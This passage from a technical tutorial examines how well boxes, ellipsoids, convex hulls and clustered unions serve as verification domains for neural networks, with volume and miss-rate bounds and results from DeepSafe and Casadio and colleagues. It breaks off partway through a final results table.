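A new sample is almost never that short. By a standard bound, the probability that its squared length is at most t × d is at most (t × e^(1−t))^(d/2) for any t below 1. With t = 1/2 and d = 384, the bound is 0.824¹⁹², or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷. So the midpoint of two ordinary data points is closer to the mean than practically any sample. Yet the density there is about 5 × 10⁴¹ times the density at a typical data point. The midpoint therefore lies well inside the 95% density level set, and restricting the verifier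 to that set wouldn't exclude it.

Averaging more points brings the result even closer to the mean. The average of ten data points has length about 6.2. If we choose the weights of 1,000 data points uniformly at random from all valid combinations, the weighted average has length about 0.9. A verifier that takes the weights as its input searches a set made up almost entirely of such averages.

The hull is also very small compared with a ball around the same data. A theorem in *Thales's theorem in higher dimensions* (2026) explains why. For any point B, the balls whose diameters are the segments from B to the data points together cover the hull.

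To prove this, we put B at the origin. A point Z then lies in the ball for V exactly when Z·V ≥ Z·Z. If Z is a weighted average of the data points, then Z·Z is the same weighted average of the numbers Z·V. An average can't be larger than all the numbers in it, so Z·V ≥ Z·Z for at least one data point V, and Z lies in the ball for that V.

If the data lie in a ball of radius R around B, each of the N covering balls has a radius of at most R/2, so its volume is at most 1/2^d of the large ball's. The hull therefore fills at most N/2^d of the large ball. For 50,000 points, this fraction is at most 5 in 100,000 in 30 dimensions and 4 in 10²⁶ in 100 dimensions.

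For data in a cube, such as images, *An Entropy Bound for Mean Dimension of Open Covers* (2026) contains a different covering argument. Every point of the hull is close to an average of t data points, with repeats allowed. To see this, draw t data points at random, using the hull point's weights as probabilities. Each coordinate lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, and averaging t draws divides the variance by t. The expected squared distance between the average and the hull point is at most d/(4t), so at least one average is within √(d/(4t)) of the hull point. There are at most N^t averages, so N^t balls of this radius cover the hull.

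The volumes of these balls add up to an upper bound on the volume of the hull. For the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 coordinates each, t = 142 gives about the best bound, and the hull takes up less than 1 part in 10¹⁶⁷⁰ of the set of all possible images. It therefore excludes almost all noise images and describes photographs far better than the set of all possible images does. It also has very little volume in which new photographs could fall.

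### Clusters and curves

A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the data form separate clusters, every box, ellipsoid and convex hull around them also contains the space between the clusters.

Suppose the data fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 10 apart, and each region is the smallest of its kind that contains both balls, with the box aligned to the line between the centres. The balls fill the following shares of each region.

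| Shape | 2 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 26% | 7 in 10¹⁵ |
| Enclosing ellipsoid | 20% | 4.5% |
| Convex hull | 27% | 8.7% |

Every convex region around the clusters contains their hull, so none can have a smaller share of its volume outside the clusters than the hull does. With 30 coordinates, at least 91% of any convex region around these data lies outside both clusters. The ellipsoid also extends 27 units from its centre along the line through the clusters, although the clusters end after 6 units. It extends this far because stretching it in this one direction adds less volume than widening it in the other 29.

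Curved data leave similar gaps. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) draws the convex hull of points on a circle as an illustration. The hull touches the circle only at the data points, because a weighted average of different points on a circle always lies strictly inside it. The same is true of a sphere in any dimension. Some embedding models scale every vector to length 1, which puts all sentence vectors on a sphere. The hull of any set of these vectors then contains no other sentence's vector, unless it is identical to one in the set.

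Data that vary in only a few ways, as photographs of one object from different angles may, can still have a convex hull with as many dimensions as the space. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested data of this kind, generated with only one degree of freedom along a bent curve that runs around a simplex. They conclude that what matters is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, regardless of the number of ways in which the data vary.

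Suppose a curve like this runs in straight lines from the origin to the point with 1 in its first coordinate and 0 elsewhere, then to the corresponding point for each of the other 29 coordinates in turn, and back to the origin. Its hull has 30 dimensions and volume 1/30!. The curve is about 43 units long, but at most about one hundred-millionth of the hull's volume lies within 0.05 of it. If all the bends were in a flat four-dimensional subspace, the hull would have only four dimensions and much less room for points far from the curve.

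Abu Zaid and colleagues fit curved data with a curved region. They train a *flow*, an invertible network that turns a simple distribution into an approximation of the data distribution. The flow maps a ball in the simple space to a curved region in the input space, so a verifier can work on the ball with the flow placed in front of the network. On the handwritten digits, their verifier returned images that looked like digits with the flow and noise without it. The region is only as accurate as the flow, which is not guaranteed to have learned the right distribution.

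### Are convex regions mostly empty?

Not all convex regions in high dimensions are mostly empty like the ones in these examples. For instance, an ellipsoid of the right size around Gaussian data is not.

Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. In d dimensions, the outer tenth of the radius contains a share 1 − 0.9^d of the volume, which is 19% for d = 2, 96% for d = 30 and 99.997% for d = 100. Standard Gaussian samples mostly have lengths close to √d when d is large. So if the ball's radius is slightly above √d, a random point of the ball and a random sample have similar lengths, and both are equally likely to point in any direction.

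For 30 standard Gaussian coordinates, the ellipsoid that contains 95% of the probability is a ball of radius 6.62. A random point in this ball has length about 6.4, and about 9% of Gaussian samples are at least that long, so the point is a little extreme but plausible. Correlated Gaussian data behave the same way, because a linear map turns the ball into the matching ellipsoid without changing any share of volume or probability.

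However, the size has to be right. Without the Gaussian assumption, the cautious rule for 95% coverage gives a radius of about 24.5. A random point in this ball has length about 23.7, and a Gaussian sample would be at least that long with probability below 10⁻⁹⁰. For Gaussian data, the cautious rule therefore produces a region that is almost entirely off-distribution.

A region is therefore empty because its shape or size doesn't match the data, not simply because it is convex or high-dimensional. Users can fix some mismatches, for example by rotating a box or shrinking an ellipsoid, but no convex shape can exclude the gaps due to clusters and curvature. Because sentences are discrete, no region of any shape can consist mainly of points that correspond to them.

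Measurements on real embeddings suggest that the data can be extremely concentrated. Casadio and colleagues embedded questions about whether the speaker is a robot as vectors with 30 coordinates, then fitted a small rotated box to each question and its reworded variants. Together these boxes filled about 6 parts in 10²³ of the volume of the box around the whole data set, yet they contained 48% of 144,500 automatically generated variants of the questions. Almost all of the large box therefore lies outside a region that holds the questions and nearly half of their variants. Cubes with side 0.1 around the individual questions filled slightly less volume and contained 38% of the variants. Because the variants are altered copies of the questions that the boxes were built around, these percentages don't measure how often an independent new question would fall inside.

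### Why volume is an imperfect measure

A single counterexample makes a property false, however little volume the counterexamples fill. In the 30-coordinate Gaussian ellipsoid of radius 6.62, only about one ten-millionth of the volume is as close to the centre as the midpoint of two typical data points. A test on a million random points of the ellipsoid would probably miss this part. A verifier has to cover it, and if the network fails there, the property is false on the ellipsoid even though the ellipsoid fits the data well.

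Violations can occupy no volume. For example, the line segment between two embeddings has zero volume in 30 dimensions, but it contains infinitely many points, and the network may change its answer along it.

Volumes can also exaggerate how much two regions differ. The box around all the robot questions has a volume of 6.14 × 10⁻⁵, the same as a cube with side 0.72. One of the cubes with side 0.1 has only about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ of that volume, although it is just seven times narrower. Making a box 10% wider in every coordinate multiplies its volume by 17 with 30 coordinates and by about 10¹⁶ with 384. The d-th root of a volume ratio is often more informative, because it gives the average ratio of widths per coordinate.

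The direction in which a region is wide also matters. If a network's output depends only on the first of 30 coordinates, making the other 29 sides of a box ten times longer multiplies its volume by 10²⁹ but doesn't change whether the property holds. Making the first side slightly longer, however, might add a counterexample.

In an experiment on medical questions, Casadio and colleagues found larger regions easier to verify. They compared cubes with side 0.1 around each question with boxes fitted to each question and its rephrasings. The fitted boxes were on average 200 times larger by volume, yet the verifier ERAN proved the property for 50% of them and only 5% of the cubes. With Marabou, a more precise verifier, the figures were 62% and 38%, so part of the gap came from ERAN's lower precision. A few very large boxes could also account for most of the average volume. Even so, the boxes are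 wide in the directions in which rephrasing moves a question and narrow in others. The cubes are equally wide in all directions, including any in which a small change alters the classifier's answer.

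## Theory: how often a new input falls inside a fitted region

A fitted region can also miss new real inputs. If the new inputs are independent of the training data and come from the same distribution, a short counting argument bounds how often this happens, even when the distribution is unknown.

The *miss rate* of a region is the probability that a new real input falls outside it, or 1 minus the coverage.

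### Leaving out one point at a time

Suppose we fit a region to N points drawn independently from one distribution, always using the same rule, such as "take the smallest box". The miss rate depends on which points we draw, so we look for its average over all draws.

Draw N + 1 points, leave out one of them, fit the region to the other N, and check whether the point we left out lies outside. That point is independent of the others and comes from the same distribution, so it is a new input as far as the region is concerned. The probability that it lies outside is therefore the average miss rate. This is true whichever point we leave out. Call a point *protruding* if it lies outside the region fitted to the other N. Adding up the N + 1 equal probabilities gives the expected number of protruding points, so

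average miss rate = (expected number of protruding points) / (N + 1).

With a single coordinate, the region is the interval from the lowest training value to the highest. Among any N + 1 different numbers, only the smallest and the largest lie outside the range of the others, so the average miss rate is 2/(N + 1). For example, after we measure the heights of 99 people, there is a 2% chance that the hundredth is shorter or taller than all of them.

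The argument fails if new inputs come from a different source than the data. For example, an attacker who writes prompts to get past a filter is not drawing from the distribution of old harmful prompts, so nothing in this section limits how often the attacker's prompts fall outside a region.

### Boxes and enclosing ellipsoids

Suppose we draw N + 1 inputs independently from the same distribution. An input falls outside the box fitted to the other N only if it alone has the lowest or highest value in some coordinate. With d coordinates, at most 2d inputs can do so, and the probability that a new input falls outside a box fitted to N inputs is therefore, on average, at most 2d/(N + 1). This bound holds even if coordinates are correlated or inputs share values.

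At most d(d + 3)/2 of the data points determine the shape of the enclosing ellipsoid. Leaving out any other point doesn't change the ellipsoid, so it still contains that point. If we leave out each point in turn, at most d(d + 3)/2 of them fall outside the ellipsoid fitted to the rest, so the average miss rate is at most d(d + 3)/2 divided by N + 1.

Take 1,904 data points, which is a plausible size for a set of labelled sentences.

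| Shape | Most points that can protrude | Limit on the miss rate, 30 coordinates | Limit on the miss rate, 384 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2d | 60/1,905 = 3.1% | 768/1,905 = 40% |
| Enclosing ellipsoid | d(d + 3)/2 | 495/1,905 = 26% | 74,304/1,905, no limit |
| Convex hull | all of them | no limit | no limit |

A limit above 1 gives no information about a probability, so this argument can't establish that the ellipsoid with 384 coordinates has a low miss rate, though it may have one. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 5,999 points for a box with 30 coordinates and 76,799 for a box with 384. An ellipsoid would need 49,499 points with 30 coordinates and about 7.4 million with 384.

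The bound for boxes is often close to the actual miss rate. If the coordinates are independent and continuous, a new point falls within the training range of each coordinate with probability 1 − 2/(N + 1), so it falls inside the box with probability (1 − 2/(N + 1))^d. For 1,904 training points, this gives a miss rate of 3.1% with 30 coordinates and 33% with 384. If all the coordinates are identical, the miss rate is only 2/(N + 1), or 0.1%.

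All of this assumes that the 1,904 points are independent, but the points in text data sets often aren't. Seven versions of each of 272 questions also make 1,904 vectors, but only 272 independent draws. If we repeat the argument leaving out a whole question at a time, at most 60 of 273 questions can have a version outside the box fitted to the others. A new question therefore has some version outside the box with probability at most 22%, compared with the 3.1% we would get by treating all 1,904 vectors as independent.

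### When the same data choose the rotation

The limit of 2d/(N + 1) also holds for a rotated box, which has just as many sides, if we fix the directions of the sides before drawing the data. It may not hold for the usual method, which computes the directions by singular value decomposition of the same points that the box encloses. Leaving out a point changes the directions of all the sides, so a point that was in the middle of the data along the old directions may stick out along the new ones.

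An extreme case is ten points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. If one is left out, the other nine vary least in its direction, so two sides of the rotated box fitted to them are perpendicular to that direction. Along it, the nine points reach at most cos 36°, or about 0.81, while the missing point is at 1 and so lies outside the box. By symmetry, each of the ten points lies outside the box fitted to the other nine. With fixed box directions, this can happen for at most four points.

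Random points in a plane rarely line up this way, but something similar happens with ordinary data in many dimensions. Suppose the data are 1,904 standard Gaussian points with 384 coordinates, so the true standard deviation is 1 in every direction. The decomposition finds the directions in which this particular sample happens to vary most and least, and the sample's standard deviation along them ranges from about 1.45 down to 0.55. The rotated box is much too narrow in the directions where the sample varies least, because new points still have standard deviation 1 there. On average, a new point violates the limits in nearly three of the 384 directions. More than 90% of new points fall outside the rotated box, compared with 33% for the ordinary box around the same data.

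With 30 coordinates, the effect is small because 1,904 points are enough to estimate 30 variances well. The miss rate rises from 3.1% to about 4%, which is still above the supposed limit.

Computing the directions from one part of the data and the sides from the rest solves this problem. The directions then don't depend on the second part, so the limit applies with N equal to the size of that part. Splitting the 1,904 points in half gives a limit of 60/953, or 6.3%, with 30 coordinates.

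The covariance ellipsoid has the same problem if we take its centre, shape and size from the same points, because every point affects the mean and the covariance matrix. Splitting the data works even better here. We compute the centre and shape from one half, then choose γ just large enough for the ellipsoid to contain the other half, so the second half determines only γ. If we add a new input to the second half, at most one of these points can lie outside the ellipsoid fitted to the others, the one with the largest Mahalanobis distance. The average miss rate is therefore at most 1/953, or about 0.1%, as long as the number of coordinates is small enough for the first half to give an invertible covariance matrix. However, the ellipsoid may have to be very large, which makes it harder to prove anything about the network on it.

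### From an average to a guarantee

A region fitted to an unlucky sample can have a much higher miss rate than the average over all possible data sets, so the average is a limited guide to the one region a user has fitted. Control theorists have studied this problem in work on the *scenario approach*.

*Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) studies convex optimisation problems in which each random data point adds one constraint. Fitting a box is one such problem. Its unknowns are the 2d limits, its objective is the total length of the sides, and the box must contain every data point. Fitting the enclosing ellipsoid is another, with d unknowns for the centre and d(d + 1)/2 for the shape, or d(d + 3)/2 in total. The paper proves that a problem with n unknowns has at most n constraints whose removal would change the solution. It then leaves out one constraint at a time, as above,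 to show that the solution violates a new random constraint with average probability at most n/(N + 1). The probability bounds for boxes and ellipsoids are cases of this theorem. The theorem doesn't cover the rotated box, because choosing its directions by singular value decomposition isn't part of a convex problem in its side lengths.

A non-negative quantity with a small average is rarely large (Markov's inequality), so the average miss rate also gives a guarantee, but one that requires many samples. For 10 unknowns, a miss rate of at most 1% and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, it takes about 100 million.

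Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, bring this down to 2,942. For a problem with n unknowns and N data points, they prove that the probability of a miss rate above ε is at most

Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to n − 1.

The bound is the probability that fewer than n of N coin tosses come up heads if each does so with probability ε. It holds with equality for problems in which exactly n constraints always determine the solution, so no tighter bound holds for all convex problems. For example, the smallest disc around 1,650 points in the plane has three unknowns. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, it contains at least 99% of the probability, whatever distribution the points came from.

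For a box around 1,904 points with 30 coordinates, n is 60. The formula gives a miss rate of at most 3.8% with 95% confidence, and at most 5.1% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵. Both are close to the 3.1% limit on the average miss rate, so random variation in the training sample matters little for boxes with few coordinates. For the ellipsoid, the miss rate is at most about 28% with 95% confidence.

A user can also estimate the miss rate without this theory. Calafiore and Campi suggest drawing fresh samples once the solution is fixed and counting how many violate it, which here means how many fall outside the region. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 new inputs, whatever the number of coordinates. This works for any shape, including a box with learned rotation or one that someone has shrunk to exclude unwanted points. The estimate no longer applies if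 the user refits the region to those inputs.

### Convex hulls and their vertices

A point lies outside the convex hull of the others exactly when it is a corner, or *vertex*, of the hull of all N + 1 points. The average miss rate of a hull fitted to N points is therefore the expected number of vertices of the hull of N + 1 points, divided by N + 1.

*An Identity Relating Moments of Functionals of Convex Hulls*, by Buchta, credits this identity to Bradley Efron, who found it in 1965 for points spread evenly over a convex body. Buchta remarks that the counting argument also holds for other distributions, as long as no single point has positive probability. The paper also extends the identity from one new point to several. Two points both lie in the hull of the rest exactly when neither is a vertex of the full hull, so the numbers of vertices determine the probability that two new points both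 fall inside, and hence the variance of the coverage.

Convex hulls do fairly well in two dimensions. Buchta quotes a classical result that the hull of n points drawn uniformly at random from a disc has about 3.38 × n^(1/3) vertices. For 1,905 points that is about 42 vertices, which gives a miss rate of 2.2%. But a box around the same data would miss at most 0.2%, and an ellipse at most 0.3%.

In higher dimensions, the hull's miss rate falls much more slowly as the number of points n grows. For points spread evenly over a smooth convex body with d dimensions, the number of vertices eventually grows like n^((d−1)/(d+1)), so the miss rate falls like n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving it takes 2^((d+1)/2) times as many points, which is about 2.8 times as many in the plane and about 46,000 times as many in 30 dimensions. For a box, doubling the data halves the upper limit on the miss rate in any number of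 dimensions.

These growth rates apply only when n is very large. For realistic n we can use the covering balls from *Thales's theorem in higher dimensions*. If the data are standard Gaussian, a new point Z can lie in the hull only if some data point V satisfies Z·V ≥ Z·Z, which means that V reaches at least as far as Z in the direction of Z. For one V, this has probability at most ½ × e^(−|Z|²/2), where |Z| is the length of Z. Averaging over Z gives ½ × 2^(−d/2), so the coverage of the hull is at most

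N / 2^(d/2 + 1).

For 1,904 points with 30 coordinates, this bound is 2.9%, and computing the probability for each V exactly instead of using the exponential bound lowers it to 0.6%. So on average the hull misses more than 99% of new points, and more than 99% of the data points are vertices. The box around the same data misses 3.1%. With 384 coordinates, the coverage of the hull is below 10⁻⁵⁴. Balestriero and colleagues quote Kabluchko and Zaporozhets's exact formula for Gaussian data. With one coordinate, it gives a miss rate of 2/(N + 1), the same as for the box, because the hull and the box are then the same interval.

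If there are no more points than coordinates, the convex hull's miss rate is 1 for any distribution that has a density. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) explain in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that the points all lie in a flat subset of lower dimension, which has zero volume, so a new point lands on it with probability 0. They conclude that computing the hull is then "ultimately useless". A box does not collapse in this way, and with 100 points and 100 independent coordinates its coverage is still about 13.5%.

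### Counting the vertices of an actual hull

We don't know the distribution of real data, so we can't calculate the expected number of vertices, but we can count the vertices of the fitted hull. This takes one membership test per data point, and each test is a linear program over the remaining points.

*Compression* theory connects this count to the miss rate. A compression rule picks a subset of the data, here the vertices, and the theory bounds the probability that one more point would change the subset. For a hull, the subset changes exactly when the new point falls outside, so this probability is the miss rate. The rule needs a property called *preference*, which for hulls means that adding a non-vertex back to the vertices doesn't change the hull. This holds because the non-vertices already lie inside the hull of the vertices.

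Under the preference property, *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) gives an upper bound on the probability that depends on the number of points kept. *Learning by Compression* (2026) simplifies the result. The number of points kept, divided by N, estimates the probability, and adding a margin gives an upper bound that holds with a chosen confidence. According to *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (2026), the upper bound cannot be improved using preference alone.

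If a hull around 1,904 points has 100 vertices, that is good evidence that it misses only a small share of new inputs. If it has 1,900 vertices, the estimated share is 99.8%, and the upper limit is too close to 100% to be useful. The 2023 paper also gives a lower limit on this share under two further conditions, one of which excludes distributions that concentrate probability on single points. With that limit, a count of 1,900 vertices is evidence that the hull misses most new inputs.

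### How many points a hull needs

Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, asked when all n points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball are vertices of their hull. They proved that, as d grows, for every fixed ε > 0:

- if n = 2^(d/2) × d^(−ε), the probability that all n points are vertices tends to 1;
- if n = 2^(d/2) × d^(3/4 + ε), it tends to 0.

The change therefore happens near n = 2^(d/2), up to a power of d.

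The first half is easier to prove than the second. By the same covering-ball argument, the hull of n − 1 points fills at most (n − 1)/2^d of the ball, so each point lies in the hull of the others with at most that probability. The expected number of points that are not vertices is then at most n²/2^d. For n = 2^(d/2) × d^(−ε), this bound equals d^(−2ε), which tends to 0 as d grows.

Balestriero and colleagues cite Bárány and Füredi's theorem to support their claim that new data almost always fall outside the hull of the training data, but they state it with a different threshold and for a different event. In their version, the probability that one new point lies in the hull of N points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. In the second half of Bárány and Füredi's theorem, the event is that at least one of n points is not a vertex of their hull. That could be a single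 point among millions, in which case nearly all new points would still fall outside the hull.

The half about missing new points is correct, because if all the points are probably vertices, any one of them probably lies outside the hull of the others. The other half, that coverage tends to 1 above their threshold, is false. When N = 2^(d/2), which is above the threshold, the hull fills at most N/2^d = 2^(−d/2) of the ball, so its coverage tends to 0 as d grows. With d = 30 the threshold is 1,092 points. We have 1,904, but their hull contains fewer than 2 in a million new points from the ball.

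The mistake doesn't weaken the argument, because the correct requirement is even higher. By the same covering argument, a hull needs at least 2^(d−1) points to contain half of all new points from a ball, which is about 537 million when d = 30. But someone who used the restated threshold to decide how much data to collect would collect far too little.

Real data don't fill a ball evenly. The hull can cover a much larger share of new inputs if the data lie close to a flat subset with few dimensions, or if their coordinates are strongly correlated and uneven. Balestriero and colleagues found some test images inside hulls when they kept only a few coordinates. Whatever the distribution, every box, rotated box or ellipsoid that contains the data also contains their hull, so its coverage is at least as high.

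The convex hull's tight fit reduces its coverage of new inputs, and the hull still includes unrealistic points. For 1,904 points with 384 Gaussian coordinates each, the hull contains almost no new samples. It also contains the midpoint of every pair of points, and these midpoints resemble no real sample.

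## Covering the data with a union of smaller regions

A single convex region around separate clusters also contains the space between them. Fitting one region to each cluster leaves that space out. The verification domain is then a *union of regions*, the set of points that lie in at least one of the regions.

How much a union helps depends on the shape of the regions. In the earlier example with 30 coordinates and two balls of radius 1, the data filled only 4.5% of the ellipsoid enclosing both balls. Two ellipsoids, one per ball, fit the data exactly. Two boxes help far less, raising the share that the balls fill from 7 in 10¹⁵ to 2 in 10¹⁴, because nearly all of each small box's volume is still in its corners, outside the ball.

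### The procedure

1. Divide the data points of one class into clusters.
2. Fit a box, hull or ellipsoid to each cluster.
3. If a piece contains data points of another class, cut them away or split the cluster further.
4. Ask the verifier to prove the property on each piece.
5. Keep the pieces with a proof and discard the rest.

The property holds on the union exactly when it holds on every piece, so the queries can run in parallel. The guarantee covers a new input only if it lies in a piece that the user kept.

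Branch and bound also splits a region, but its pieces cover the whole region, so any counterexample in it is in at least one piece. Clustering changes the region, and the new domain may exclude a counterexample that lies between two clusters.

If the network misclassifies a training point, the property fails on every piece that contains that point, however finely the data is clustered. The baseline network of Casadio and colleagues classified 93.87% of its training questions correctly. Dividing their 3,400 questions into 50 clusters gives an average of 68 questions per cluster. If errors were independent, a cluster of that size would be free of them only about 1.4% of the time.

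*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) adds a merging step. The method starts from shapes at a hidden layer that come from small, individually verified input regions. It clusters these shapes, verifies a hull around each cluster, then tries to merge the verified hulls in pairs, closest first. Each merged region needs a new proof because it is larger than the two it replaces.

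### Choosing the clusters

*K-means* needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It starts with k random centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The result can depend on the random start. Every point must join a cluster, so one outlier can greatly enlarge the box around its cluster.

*HDBSCAN* finds the number of clusters from the data, given a minimum cluster size m set by the user. It measures how isolated each point is by the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, and treats isolated points as further from everything else. It then links all the points into a tree with the smallest total distance and removes the links one by one, longest first. When a group breaks into two parts with at least m points each, they become separate clusters. Smaller fragments count as noise. The final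 clusters are the ones that persist longest as the links are removed.

Kezins and colleagues preferred HDBSCAN to k-means because they didn't know how many groups of harmful prompts to expect. They measured distance by the angle between vectors and fitted a rotated box to each cluster. Leaving out the points that HDBSCAN labels as noise keeps the boxes tight, but if a tenth of the training points are left out, roughly a tenth of new inputs will resemble them and may have no guarantee either.

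Labels can also determine the number of clusters. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) first runs k-means with as many clusters as there are labels. If a cluster contains several labels, it runs k-means again inside that cluster, with one new cluster for each label present, and repeats this until every cluster has a single label. The shape fitted to a cluster may still contain labelled points of another class.

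### DeepSafe's regions and results

DeepSafe's preprint, published as a conference paper in 2018, uses a ball around each cluster's centre. The radius is the average distance from the centre to the cluster's points rather than the largest, because the edge of a cluster may lie close to another class. The ball therefore leaves out the points that are further away than average, often about half of them.

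For each ball, the verifier Reluplex searches for a point where a particular wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. Each wrong label is a separate query, so ruling out only some of them can still be useful. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a network that reads traffic lights, where a proof that it never mistakes green for red has value even if it sometimes mistakes green for yellow.

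They tested one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with about 2.66 million labelled inputs. Clustering produced 7,100 clusters of more than one point, averaging 375 points each, and 146 single points. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters for up to 12 hours each. It proved 18 completely safe, ruled out some wrong labels for 9 others but ran out of time on the remaining labels, reached no conclusion for 3, and found counterexamples in 6. The preprint gives no outcome for the other 4.

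The 18 proofs cover only a small part of the balls. Reluplex can't express Euclidean distance, so Gopinath and colleagues replaced each ball with the set of points whose absolute coordinate differences from the centre add up to at most the radius. This set lies inside the ball, so any counterexample found in it is also in the ball. (The preprint has the inequality behind this reversed.) With five coordinates, the set has only about 5% of the ball's volume.

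For the six clusters with counterexamples, the network's developers considered a counterexample realistic only if the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds matched those of nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. Gopinath and colleagues searched each of these clusters again on two slices where these three values were fixed. They found no counterexamples in two clusters and some in the other four. The developers accepted these as real errors but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

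The same clustering split 60,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits into 4,524 clusters of about 13 images each and 3,029 single images. Reluplex found counterexamples in all ten of the densest clusters, for every wrong digit in eight of them and for all but one wrong digit in the other two. Reluplex is an early verifier, but a faster one could not prove a region safe where a counterexample exists.

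### Moving one side of a box

Boxes fitted to clusters that ignore labels may contain points of the wrong class. The shrinking algorithm of Casadio and colleagues removes each unwanted point u by moving one side of the box just past it. The algorithm considers only the side closer to u in each coordinate, and moves whichever of these sides excludes the fewest wanted points.

Suppose the wanted points are (0, 3), (1, 8), (4, 0), (6, 10), (9, 6) and (10, 2), so the box runs from 0 to 10 in both coordinates. The unwanted point is (3, 9). In the first coordinate, the lower limit is closer to the unwanted point, and raising it past 3 would lose (0, 3) and (1, 8). In the second, the upper limit is closer, and lowering it below 9 would lose only (6, 10). The algorithm therefore lowers the top of the box to just under 9.

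Casadio and colleagues move the limit past the point by e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding this to a coordinate such as 0.1 changes nothing, and the unwanted point u stays on the edge of the box. A larger step would fix this, but it must also be large enough for the network to change its answer. If the network favours the other class at u by a score margin of M, and the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, the property can hold only on boxes at least M/L away from u. In the example, refitting the box to the five remaining points lowers its top to 8 without losing any more points, and leaves a gap of 1 between the box and u.

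The losses add up when there are many unwanted points. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) shrank a box around 1,904 questions, with 384 coordinates each, until it contained no negative examples, which left only 8% of the questions inside. When they rotated the box first, 80% stayed inside.

### The four points in two clusters

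In the four-point example, the network computes |x₁| + |x₂|, and its output should be at least 0.5. The output falls below 0.5 somewhere in every convex region that contains all four points. The points can instead be split into the clusters {(1, 0), (0, 1)} and {(−1, 0), (0, −1)}.

The hull of the first cluster is the line segment between its two points. Both coordinates are non-negative there and add up to 1, so the output is always 1. The output is also always 1 on the other segment, where both coordinates are negative or zero. The property therefore holds on both hulls.

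The box around the first cluster is the square from 0 to 1 in both coordinates. Both this box and the one around the second cluster contain the origin, where the output is 0, so the property fails in each. Violations fill 12.5% of each box's area, the same share as in the single large box. Rotated boxes succeed if we first subtract each cluster's average, because they then shrink to the two segments. Without that step, singular value decomposition doesn't determine a direction for these clusters and may return the ordinary boxes.

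The choice of clusters matters as much as the shape. If we pair opposite points, both segments pass through the origin and the property fails. K-means would avoid this pairing because its objective, the total squared distance to the centres, is 4 for opposite pairs and 2 for neighbouring pairs. The two ways to pair neighbours both have a total of 2, so the random start determines which one k-means returns. The property holds for both, but only one of the two unions contains the point (0.5, 0.5).

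The segments have no area, so new inputs spread over the plane would almost never fall on them. We can enlarge each segment to include all points within a distance s of it. This lowers the output by at most √2 × s, so the property still holds for s up to about 0.35. At that value, the two enlarged regions have a total area of about 2.8. The hull of all four points has a smaller area, 2, and the property fails on it.

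### What splitting costs in coverage

Each piece has its own edges, and new inputs can fall outside any of them. Suppose we divide the input space into k cells before seeing the data, and fit a box to the points in each cell. The leave-one-out argument for a single box now applies within each cell, so at most 2d points per cell can protrude, or 2dk in total. The average miss rate is therefore at most

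2dk / (N + 1).

The table gives this limit for 1,904 points. The last column gives the actual miss rate with 30 coordinates, assuming the cells are separate and equally likely and the coordinates within each cell are independent.

| Boxes | Limit, 384 coordinates | Limit, 30 coordinates | Miss rate, 30 independent coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 81% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
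| 5 | no limit | 16% | 15% |
| 10 | no limit | 31% | 27% |
| 30 | no limit | 94% | 61% |

With k boxes, keeping the limit constant takes k times as much data. For enclosing ellipsoids, the limit stops being informative sooner, at four pieces with 30 coordinates. Splitting the data can also leave clusters with too few points to span the space, which makes their convex hulls flat. This happens with 384 coordinates and five clusters of about 381 points each, and the union of the hulls then has zero coverage if the data have a density.

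Using many smaller boxes also reduces coverage on real embeddings. In the 2022 paper, Casadio and colleagues needed 29 boxes to exclude all negative examples without shrinking the boxes. Those 29 boxes contained 15% of new positive questions, compared with 74% for a single box.

### Clusters that depend on the same data

The limit of 2dk/(N + 1) holds only if the cells are fixed in advance. K-means computes the cells from the same points that the boxes enclose, so leaving out one point can move the clusters.

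For example, take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and let k-means find the best two clusters. The boxes are then intervals. With fixed cells, at most four of the five points could lie outside the intervals fitted to the others, but all five do if we rerun k-means each time we leave a point out. Leaving out 3 gives the clusters {1, 2} and {4, 5}, and 3 falls between them. Leaving out 2 gives {1} and {3, 4, 5}, because grouping 1 with 3 would give a larger total squared distance. So 2 also falls between the clusters, and by symmetry so does 4. The points 1 and 5 are at the ends, so they always lie outside. Removing 2, 3 or 4 leaves a gap in the sample, and k-means puts the boundary there.

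Splitting the data solves this too. We run k-means on one half and assign each point of the other half to the nearest centre. The cells don't depend on the second half, so the limit applies to boxes fitted to it. With 952 points in each half, 30 coordinates and five boxes, the limit is 300/953, or 31%, about twice the limit for fixed cells and all the data. HDBSCAN needs an extra rule because it doesn't assign every possible point to a cluster. The argument also fails for shrunk boxes, because they already leave out some of their own training points. Counting how many fresh inputs fall inside the final union works in all these cases.

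### Choosing the number of pieces

The two extremes are a single region that encloses all the data and a separate tiny region for each data point. Casadio and colleagues tried both on their two sets of questions, using the verifier ERAN and vectors with 30 coordinates.

| | Robot questions, one shrunk box | Robot questions, 3,400 cubes | Medical questions, one shrunk box | Medical questions, 989 cubes |
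|---|---|---|---|---|
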